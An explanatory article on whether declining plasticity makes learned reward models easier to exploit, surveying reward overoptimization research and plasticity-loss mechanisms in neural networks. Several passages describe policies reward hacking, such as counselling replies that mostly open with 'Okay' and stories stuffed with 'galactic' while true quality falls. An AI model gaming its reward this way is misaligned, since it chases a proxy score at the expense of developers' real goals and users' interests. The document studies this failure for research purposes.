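# Does declining plasticity in learned reward models make them easier to exploit?

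## Reward models and how policies exploit them

A reward model is a neural network that takes an output, such as an answer to a question, and returns one number meant to predict how much people would like it. Developers use reward models because people can't judge the millions of outputs that a system produces during training. They collect a limited set of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score all later outputs. Training then adjusts the system, which researchers call the policy, to raise its score. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Image generators and robot controllers can be trained in the same way.

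A reward model's score only approximates how good an output is, and a policy trained hard enough against it tends to produce outputs that score well without being good. Researchers have found that networks trained for a long time on changing data can lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data within a fixed training budget. Some reward models are trained repeatedly on changing data, so a reward model with little plasticity left might be easier to exploit.

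Declining plasticity may make reward models easier to exploit, but this doesn't follow from the definitions. Exploitation depends on the scores a reward model gives now, while plasticity is its ability to learn from new data. A reward model with no plasticity would be safe to optimize against if its current scores were right wherever the policy went, and a freshly initialized network has plenty of plasticity but gives useless scores. Lost plasticity makes exploitation easier only if it leads to wrong scores on outputs the policy reaches.

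### From preferences to a score

The raw material is pairs. A person sees a prompt x and two responses, and picks the better one. Most developers then assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's actual choice, averaged over all pairs. A reward model that gives both responses in every pair the same score has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the response the person chose scores one point higher than the other,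 and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with a "head" that returns a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons.

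The policy then trains to maximize

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy at the start. The KL divergence is the average, over the current policy's own outputs, of the log of how much likelier each output has become. Its unit is the nat. At 2 nats, a typical output is about seven times (e²) as likely as it was before training. The coefficient λ sets the price of moving away. Developers add this penalty precisely because they don't trust the reward model everywhere.

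The usual algorithm for this step has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO adds another network, the critic, which predicts the reward the policy will receive. Subtracting this prediction from the actual reward gives a less noisy signal of which outputs did better than expected.

| Network | What it learns from | What happens when it is wrong |
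| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | Preferences between outputs | The goal itself is wrong, and the policy trains toward bad outputs |
| Critic | Rewards that the policy's outputs receive | Policy updates get noisier or less effective; the goal stays the same |
| Policy | Rewards, with the critic's predictions as a baseline | The outputs are worse |

A critic that stops learning mostly harms the policy's training, whereas an error in the reward model can make a bad output count as a good one. Evidence about plasticity in critics therefore doesn't carry over to reward models without further argument, though the two are easy to confuse because both score how good something is.

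### Gold reward rises, then falls

Optimizing against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that real quality improves only at first and then often gets worse. This is called reward overoptimization, or reward hacking.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized policies against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

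They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone: draw n responses, and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is close to log n − (n−1)/n. The alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward R followed

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

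Here α reflects how much optimization helps early on, and β how fast the results worsen. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then found that it still held up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), which is a better test than a good fit to the original data. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

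With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This is at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, where the gold reward is α²/(4β) = 1.25. The last column shows a more fragile reward model with the same α and twice the β.

| KL (nats) | n needed | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
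| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | −0.84 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.80 | −2.40 |

The curve for reinforcement learning is longer and flatter. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at about 1.36 when d = e^(α/β − 1) ≈ 2.7, and returns to zero only at d ≈ 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55 nats. In the experiments, too, gold reward rose and fell far more slowly with increasing KL divergence under PPO than under best-of-n sampling.

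Larger reward models did better. β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so nearly all the benefit of a larger reward model was a slower decline in the gold score. More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't change the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially, so the reward models had lacked information rather than training steps. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes tested, reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence.

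These results date from October 2022 and GPT-3-era models, and later work has extended them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold reward, they found the same hump-shaped curve. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted it with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

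The effect of data, which the 2022 study left untidy, now has a law of its own. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among responses whose true quality varies at random with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in gold reward from M comparisons and a KL budget of K is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

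where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term is there because a policy that moves only K nats can't be much more selective than someone picking the best of e^K random draws. The M term is there because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and there is no information for choosing among the rest. Whichever is smaller sets the ceiling. On this account the KL budget should grow with log M, so a hundred times as much data justifies only about 4.6 more nats of optimization.

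They then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Peak gold reward followed √(log M) closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fits about as well (0.990 against 0.992), but √M fits much worse (0.803). They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so the law is still untested when reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights.

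### Why the score goes wrong

The standard explanation is distribution shift. The reward model learns from labeled responses, but optimization moves the policy toward different kinds of responses that have no labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's outputs.

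Gao and colleagues argue that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls. If the proxy score equals a normally distributed gold score plus such noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise. The gold reward then rises by only a fraction of the proxy's rise, equal to the variance of the gold score divided by the total variance. For example, if the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, the gold reward rises by three quarters of a point for each proxy point. It rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. They attribute the decline mostly to reward models failing outside their training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. This is their interpretation of β, and they didn't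 test it directly.

*Helping or Herding?* provides more direct evidence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, identical except for their random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning. Their accuracy on held-out comparisons was similar. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. As a policy was trained against one reward model, the different reward models' rankings of its outputs diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The preference data didn't determine how to score outputs unlike those it contained.

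A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but it doesn't stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. Those errors remain, and the labeled responses often came from a different policy, so staying near the starting point may not keep the policy near the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping, since the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

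Rafailov and colleagues list a second explanation, that reward models pick up spurious correlations. The two explanations would be hard to separate in practice, since a correlation between length and quality does little damage until the policy moves to outputs where the correlation no longer holds.

The obvious remedy is to label some of the policy's new outputs and update the reward model on them, which is where the reward model's ability to learn could start to matter.

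### Measuring exploitability

Exploitability is the gold reward lost when a policy optimizes to a given strength against a reward model. The number of training steps does not adequately measure that strength. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs a policy is likely to produce, the policy improves very slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks them. The time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3. After a fixed number of steps, such a reward model could look robust only because the policy had hardly moved.

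Comparing reward models at equal KL divergence avoids that problem. In the table of made-up curves, the two reward models differ by 0.2 points of gold reward at 1 nat and by 1.25 points at 6.25 nats. This works as long as the optimization method stays the same. Comparing different methods at equal KL divergence is misleading because PPO produces much more of it than best-of-n sampling does. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy reward. Scores from different reward models need a common scale before they can be compared, so Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores to average zero on the starting policy and rescaled the proxy scores. Eisenstein and colleagues also train roughly to convergence at several values of λ, since a policy taken partway through training may have a lower reward than is achievable at its KL divergence.

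Measuring against a gold reward can also understate overoptimization. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a 2022 experiment in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. But Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models with the same pretraining share errors, so a test like this probably understates overoptimization. Mean rewards also miss disagreements over the highest-scoring outputs, which affect the policy most, so *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares whole distributions of scores.

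Many evaluations report held-out accuracy, the share of labeled pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, instead of optimizing a policy against the model. Measuring accuracy takes far less compute, but it ignores how far apart the scores are, and the pairs usually come from policies other than the one being optimized. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among the top models on RewardBench, then the standard accuracy benchmark.

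*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) partly improves on its predecessor. It tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and results in best-of-16 sampling. The correlation mostly disappeared when policies were trained with PPO against 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar policies, and some top-scoring ones did badly because they started from a different base model than the policy. Best-of-16 sampling amounts to less than 2 nats of KL divergence, so it still selects among fairly ordinary outputs. A reward model can rank those well and still fail on the outputs that stronger optimization would find.

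## How a neural network loses the ability to learn

Labeling a policy's new outputs helps only if the reward model can still learn from the labels. The usual test for lost plasticity trains two networks of the same design on the same new data for the same number of steps, one starting from the weights left by earlier training and the other from random weights. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (revised in 2026), define loss of plasticity as how much higher the previously trained network's error is at the end. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones, because a network can forget everything and still learn new tasks well.

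Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and from agents that play games or control simulated robots. The agents' networks are critics and policies, not reward models, but all of these networks learn by gradient descent. Training computes how the error would change with each weight (the gradient) and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, so a weight whose gradient is zero doesn't change.

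### Units that stop receiving gradients

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of the inputs x_j from the previous layer, z = Σ w_j x_j + b. It applies an activation function to z and passes the result, h, to the next layer through outgoing weights u_k. Many networks use the ReLU function, h = max(0, z), which has a slope of 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative.

Write δ_k for how strongly the error depends on the weighted sum at unit k of the next layer. The chain rule then gives

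- gradient of outgoing weight u_k = δ_k · h
- gradient of incoming weight w_j = (Σ_k δ_k u_k) · (slope at z) · x_j

Suppose z is negative on every training input. Then h is 0, so the outgoing weights get no gradient. The slope is also 0, so the incoming weights and b get no gradient either. Even a large error therefore changes none of these parameters, and the unit is dead. It can recover only if its inputs change enough to make z positive again, either because an earlier layer has changed or because new kinds of data have arrived.

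Units with a tanh activation function fail more gradually. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which is 1 at z = 0, about 0.07 at z = 2 and about 0.01 at z = 3. For the same error signal, the incoming weights of a unit at z = 3 get a gradient about a hundred times smaller than at z = 0. A unit with a slope this close to zero is called saturated. Sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, also saturate. Their slope is at most 0.25, and less than 0.007 at z = 5.

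A saturated tanh unit outputs nearly 1 or −1, so its outgoing weights still get gradients. But if it outputs nearly 1 on every input, it only adds a constant to the next layer. If it outputs nearly 1 on some inputs and nearly −1 on others, it still separates the two groups, but training can barely change which inputs fall in each. Klein and colleagues describe robot-control runs in which the policy's tanh outputs saturated and the agent never resumed learning.

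### The dormancy score

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure that also catches units that are almost inactive. A unit's dormancy score is its mean absolute activation over a set of inputs, divided by the average of that quantity across its layer:

s_i = mean|h_i| / (layer average of mean|h|)

A unit is dormant at threshold τ if its score, its mean absolute activation divided by the layer average, is τ or less. In a layer of four units with mean absolute activations of 2.0, 1.0, 0.98 and 0.02, the average is 1, so the scores equal the activations. The last unit is dormant at a threshold of 0.025 but not at 0, because only a unit whose activation is always zero is dormant at 0.

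Because the score is relative to the layer average, a unit can be classed as dormant without changing. If the first unit's activation rises from 2 to 200, the layer average rises to 50.5 and the other three scores fall to about 0.020, 0.019 and 0.0004. All three are now below the 0.025 threshold for dormancy, although two of those units work as before. Klein and colleagues point out that the score also misses saturated tanh units, since an output stuck near 1 is a high activation.

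Sokar and colleagues tracked dormancy in deep Q-networks (DQN), agents that play Atari games by predicting the future reward of each possible action, which is a critic's job. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and used a dormancy threshold of 0. The share of dormant units rose steadily during training. They found the same trend in another Atari agent and in an agent that controls simulated robots.

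The researchers then looked for the cause. A DQN agent's inputs change as its play leads it into new situations, and its targets change because they depend partly on its own predictions. When the researchers held the inputs steady by training an agent on a fixed set of recorded games, dormancy still rose. When they also fixed the targets, it fell. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, dormancy likewise fell with fixed labels and jumped each time the researchers shuffled them. More training steps per step of play also produced more dormant units.

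Other experiments show plasticity loss even when only the inputs change and the targets don't. Reward models may be vulnerable to this because the answers they score change most as a policy trains, while people's preferences between two given answers are fairly stable.

### Growing weights, falling rank and sharper curvature

A network can also lose plasticity while its units stay active. Weights tend to grow during long training, and large weights push units toward saturation. A tanh unit at z = 0.5 has a slope of 0.79. If its incoming weights and b grow sixfold, z becomes 3 and the slope drops to 0.01. Growth also reduces the relative effect of each step, since a step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. In networks with normalization layers, which rescale a layer's sums to a standard size, doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged, so only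 their direction matters. A step of a given size turns large weights through a smaller angle, which has an effect like lowering the learning rate.

Klein and colleagues attribute some of this growth in critics to their targets. As an agent improves, its critic has to predict larger rewards, and large prediction errors produce large gradients. A reward model trained on comparisons has no such targets, because its loss depends only on score differences. But the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between responses it already ranks correctly, which also favors larger weights.

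Effective rank measures how many independent directions a layer's features use. The features form a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how large the features are in each direction. The effective rank is the smallest k for which the first k singular values make up at least 99% of the sum of all of them. If the values are 40, 30, 20 and 10, the first three make up 90% of the sum, so the effective rank is 4. If the largest grows to 8,000 and the others stay the same, it makes up 99.3% of the sum by itself, and the effective rank falls to 1.

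If a reward model's last layer has collapsed to one direction, v, the features of an output x are a(x)·v, where a(x) is a number. A linear output head with weights w then gives x the score a(x)·(w·v), so changing w multiplies every score by the same factor. Retraining the head could preserve the ranking, reverse it or make all scores equal, but it couldn't move just one bad output below the good ones. Training would have to change the earlier layers to do that.

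Smaller drops in rank are harder to interpret. Klein and colleagues report that in agents trained on recorded data, the link between rank and performance depends on details such as the learning rate and activation function. Only a collapse to a very low rank was a reliable sign that an agent had failed to learn.

Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Near a minimum, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. Training is stable only if η is below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature. If the largest curvature is 100, the smallest is 1, and η is 0.01, the distance along the direction with the smallest curvature shrinks by 1% per step and halves in about 69 steps. If the largest curvature rises to 1,000 and η is reduced to 0.001 to keep training stable, halving that distance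 takes about 690 steps, ten times as many, even though no units have saturated or died.

Flat directions can also be a problem. In a direction with almost no curvature, the gradient barely changes as the weights move, so if it starts near zero, it stays there and training barely moves the weights in that direction. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) found that networks lost plasticity as they lost directions of curvature across several image tasks. Earlier explanations each failed to account for the loss of plasticity in some of their settings. A few directions can become very steep while many others flatten out.

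### Thousands of tasks in a row

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extensive tests on long sequences of tasks. The researchers paired classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, to make two-way tasks such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on one pair at a time, with 250 passes through that pair's 1,200 training images, and tested it on 200 others before moving on. They reset the output layer for each task and kept all the other weights. The tasks don't get harder, so a lasting decline in accuracy has to come from the network.

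Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden units. The preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) reports a fall from 89% to 77%. The learning rate affected when the decline began but didn't prevent it. Networks trained at the largest rate shown did best on the first two tasks and then fell below the linear network, while those trained at smaller rates improved for a while before declining. The researchers ran each setting 30 times, and one of them independently reproduced the preprint's result to rule out a bug.

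Their next experiment more closely resembles how developers add new comparisons to a reward model's training data. An 18-layer network learned to recognize five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, always training on all the classes so far. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same images. Previous training improved accuracy at first but began to reduce it after 40 classes. At 100 classes, the network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch. Meanwhile, more units became inactive and the rank of the features fell.

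They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to change only the inputs. For each new task they shuffled the pixels of all 60,000 images in the same way and kept the labels. Over 800 tasks, accuracy rose at first and then fell steadily. Changing the inputs alone is therefore enough to cause plasticity loss. Networks with more units per layer lost less plasticity, but even the largest, with 10,000 per layer, lost some.

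PPO can fail in a similar way. Dohare and colleagues used it to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, with friction held constant. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed every time. Most of the network's units had become dormant, its rank had dropped and its weights had kept growing. The reward was a fixed formula based on distance and effort, so the collapse was in the networks PPO trains, not in the reward.

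Limiting the size of the weights often prevented the decline. With L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, networks kept improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. In the walking task the same penalty reduced the damage, but it also made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behavior.

### Separate causes

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, found at least two ways for a network to lose plasticity. One comes from the optimizer. Adam, which is widely used, sizes each step by dividing a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. By default, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the first average, while its square has a weight of only 0.001 in the second. If the gradients have been close to zero for a long time and suddenly jump to g, the first step is 0.1g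 / √(0.001g²), or about 3.2 times its size under a steady gradient. If the gradient stays at g, the ratio reaches about 6.6 by the twelfth step.

Steps that large can kill units. Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to memorize random labels for MNIST images, then randomized the labels again and continued training. Adam soon became unstable and left most of the ReLU units dead. Updating Adam's average of squared gradients faster and adding a larger constant to the denominator prevented this. A reward model that has nearly memorized its comparisons could take similarly large steps when a new batch arrives.

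The other way a network can lose the ability to learn involves no dead units. In one experiment, one copy of a network was trained by gradient descent on a changing task, while the weights of a second copy were moved in random directions by steps of the same size. The curvature of the loss increased in both copies, but along the most sharply curved directions it grew much faster in the trained one. Training made new tasks harder to learn than an equal amount of random movement did.

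Researchers trained 128 DQN agents on simple games built from image datasets to see what predicts plasticity. Every 5,000 steps they copied the network, trained the copies on ten random functions for 2,000 steps each, and used the remaining error to measure plasticity. They compared this error with the size of the weights, the rank of the features, the rank of the weights and the number of dead units. All four correlated weakly with plasticity, and each correlation changed sign between settings. For example, larger weights went with greater plasticity loss when the games used CIFAR-10 images, but with slightly less when they used MNIST.

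In the learning curves examined, older networks made slower progress but didn't get stuck at a high error. This fits the curvature explanation. It also means that a test's result can depend on how long training lasts, since a network that looks impaired after 2,000 steps might catch up after 20,000.

Layer normalization, which rescales the sums within each layer, was among the most effective remedies and improved results across 57 Atari games. But Dohare and colleagues found that normalization increased plasticity loss in their tests. The studies used different networks and tasks, so neither result supports a general rule.

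According to Klein and colleagues' summary of *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al., 2024), a network first erases its old predictions when its task changes, which can push a unit's sums up or down for all inputs at once. A ReLU unit dies if its sums all become negative. If they all become positive, it still gets gradients but computes only a linear function, so the network becomes less able to represent complicated functions. The dormancy score doesn't detect these linearized units. Lyle and colleagues also link growing weights to sharper curvature and large targets to poorly conditioned features, so a remedy for one cause may leave the others in place.

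### Failing to fit and failing to generalize

Trainability is a network's ability to reduce its error on new training data. A trainable network can still generalize poorly, meaning that it fits the new examples but does badly on others of the same kind. Many studies use "loss of plasticity" for both the loss of trainability and poor generalization.

The standard example of poor generalization comes from Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams's *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020). A warm start begins a new round of training from the weights of the previous round. Dohare and colleagues recount that a network trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it could perform much worse than one trained on all of it from the start. Both networks finished training on the same data, so the difference came from their starting weights. Lyle and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting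 the limited early data.

Klein and colleagues describe later experiments with both outcomes. In one, warm-started networks had high accuracy on their training data but made more errors on test data. In another, using PPO, both training and test performance got worse as the data changed more. The main ImageNet results from Dohare and colleagues are test accuracies, so by themselves they don't show whether the networks had lost the ability to fit their training data or to generalize from it.

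If a reward model had lost trainability, its loss on the new comparisons would stay high, and developers would notice during training. If it had lost only the ability to generalize, it would fit those comparisons as well as a fresh model does but still misjudge similar outputs. Developers would need to test it on comparisons it hasn't trained on to detect this.

### Is dormancy a cause or a symptom?

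Dead units can stop a network from learning. If every unit in a layer is dead and no connection bypasses the layer, no gradient reaches the layers before it. The dispute is over networks in which some units are dormant but many others still work.

Sokar and colleagues argue that dormancy itself does harm. When they trained a network with many dormant units to imitate a better agent, it got worse, while a randomly initialized network kept improving on the same task. But the two networks presumably also differed in weight size and curvature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dormancy. Reinitializing selected units provides better evidence. Agents improved when the researchers reinitialized dormant units, and performance collapsed when they reinitialized random units or the most active ones. The dormancy score therefore identifies units that an agent can do without. But reinitializing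 a unit changes its weights and gradients as well as its activity, and any of these changes could explain the improvement.

Klein and colleagues leave open whether dormant units cause plasticity loss or only accompany it. Lyle and colleagues found that the correlation between dead units and plasticity changes between settings, so more dead units don't always mean less plasticity. Dead units could still do harm in particular cases, since a correlation can change sign when other causes vary. Curvature doesn't fully explain plasticity loss either. In an Atari experiment that Klein and colleagues describe, an optimizer designed to find flatter regions greatly reduced curvature, yet agents did better with periodic resets, which left curvature much higher.

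*Rethinking Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2026) argues that dormant units are a symptom of a network being trapped at a local optimum. Weights that were optimal for an old task may be a poor local optimum for the new one. Training then adjusts the other weights and suppresses the units it can't fix, which become dormant. On this account, the network could still learn a sufficiently different task, because its weights would no longer be at a local optimum.

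He tested this with two critics that PPO had trained for 20 million steps on a simulated running robot, one with many dormant units and one with few. He then trained both, along with a randomly initialized network, to predict a made-up function of 17 variables from 1,000 examples. All three learned about equally well, so a high dormancy score doesn't always mean a network has lost plasticity.

The evidence for traps is weaker. A trapped network should stop improving at a high error, but Lyle and colleagues found that older networks kept improving more slowly, even though the test functions were random and unrelated to the original games. One possible reason their results differ from He's is that their functions varied extremely rapidly while He's was mostly smooth, so a partly dormant network may have had enough working units for He's task. He's experiments used a single environment, and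 the paper is described in its own text as "an incomplete version". It also contains a proof that dormancy is equivalent to a zero gradient, but that is the gradient of a unit's output with respect to its inputs. Whether training can change the unit depends on the gradient of the error with respect to the unit's weights.

Some researchers therefore measure those gradients as well as activations. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked both in agents learning difficult robot-control tasks. In large critics, dormancy rose and gradients collapsed late in training, while the policies deteriorated little. Resets greatly improved these agents, which suggests that lost plasticity had been holding them back. Randomly removing a large share of the weights before training prevented both symptoms, and resets then gave no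 benefit. Because activity and gradients declined together, the experiment doesn't show which is the better warning sign. The decline in large critics also shows that a larger network doesn't always retain more plasticity, even though Dohare and colleagues found that wider networks lost less of it on MNIST.

A small gradient is also ambiguous, because a network that already fits its data has one too. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) therefore divided the squared size of the gradient by the current loss and multiplied the result by a measure of how consistent the gradient is across small batches of data. To compare this score with other measures, they saved networks throughout long sequences of tasks, trained them further on new tasks, and recorded how much each reduced its loss. They then counted how often the score and each of the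 other measures correctly predicted which of two saved networks was more trainable.

| Measure | Slowly changing regression | Shuffled MNIST | Shuffled clothing images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient size and consistency | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Effective rank of features | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Rank of curvature matrix | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Share of active units | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

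These figures are for a single training step. The networks tested on clothing images had trained only on shuffled digits. Ties count as errors, so the 0.35 for active units doesn't necessarily mean that networks with more active units learned less. The networks were tiny, with at most three hidden layers of 100 units.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a network can learn nothing even when its features have high rank. In their regression example, the features distinguish all but two of the possible inputs and are zero on those two. The output weights also start at zero. The new task requires different answers for exactly those two inputs, so every gradient on it is zero, even though the features have nearly the highest possible rank. Plasticity therefore depends on which data come next, and features that separate a policy's old outputs well may not help with its new ones.

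The gradient measure predicts plasticity loss well but doesn't establish its cause, because it doesn't explain why the gradient became weak. For a small enough step, the relative fall in loss is the learning rate times the squared gradient divided by the loss, so the measure is close to the thing it predicts. Its accuracy over 100 steps is more impressive, at 0.98 on the regression tasks and 0.90 on shuffled MNIST. The measure also needs labels for the new data. Developers who have those labels can instead test plasticity directly by training a copy of the reward model on them and comparing it with a fresh start. For a language reward model, a fresh start normally means the original pretrained language model with a new output head, since a randomly initialized network would be too weak a baseline to be useful.

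## How lost plasticity could make a reward model exploitable

Lost plasticity can help a policy exploit a reward model only through a cycle of labeling and retraining:

1. The policy finds outputs that the reward model scores too highly.
2. People label some of these outputs and prefer the alternatives.
3. Developers train the reward model on the new labels, starting from its current weights.
4. The reward model has lost plasticity, so it fails to absorb the correction.
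5. The flaw stays open, and the policy keeps using it.

Each link has conditions, and most of them have nothing to do with plasticity.

### What must be true at each link

To exploit a flaw in the reward model, the policy has to be able to produce outputs that the reward model scores too highly, which is usually easy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to counsel patients, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. Within 200 training steps, the share of replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. When they trained the same kind of model to write stories, almost all of its stories eventually contained the word "galactic". In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while results on an outside benchmark fell.

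The new labels then have to expose the flaw. Comparing two replies that both start with "Okay" doesn't show how much people value that opening. If 60% of replies start that way and people compare two at random, 48% of the pairs contain exactly one such reply. If 98% of replies start that way, fewer than 4% of the pairs do. As the policy exploits a flaw more often, the flaw therefore gets harder to correct from the policy's own outputs, even if the reward model has perfect plasticity. Comparing the policy's outputs with those of an older model avoids this problem.

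Lost plasticity can explain a reward model's failure to learn a correction only if a fresh model succeeds with the same labels and training budget. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad behaviors they had discovered, but the policy still hacked it. The labels may have been inadequate, or the policy may have found other ways to exploit the reward model.

A reward model can also fail because it is too small. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, simulated a policy that chooses a point in ten-dimensional space, where the true value has a single sharp peak. They updated the reward model in each of 4,000 rounds, using the 50 most recent points. The policy ended up far from the peak when the reward model had two layers of 32 units, but this problem largely disappeared with 256 units per layer. A newly initialized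 network of the same small size might have failed too.

But the small network did much better when it kept training on all past points instead of only the latest 50. The policy then approached the peak, even though the researchers never reset the reward model. Thousands of rounds of training hadn't stopped the reward model from learning. It had some protection against losing plasticity, because its activation function never has a slope of exactly zero and the researchers used weight decay, which limits how large weights grow.

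Finally, fixing the flaw has to reduce exploitation. Gauthier and colleagues describe a policy that moves into a region where the reward model overestimates quality. New labels correct the error there, but by then the policy has moved to another poorly labeled region, so exploitation continues even though every correction works. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other can also settle on shared blind spots. To distinguish these problems from lost plasticity, developers can rescore the old exploits after retraining. A reward model that has lost plasticity will still overrate them, but if the policy has moved on, the model will score them correctly and its errors will be elsewhere.

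Rescoring also helps rule out a problem with the critic. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that when the reward keeps changing, the critic has to be plastic enough to follow it. A critic that can't keep up may keep predicting high rewards for an exploit after the reward model has stopped giving them.

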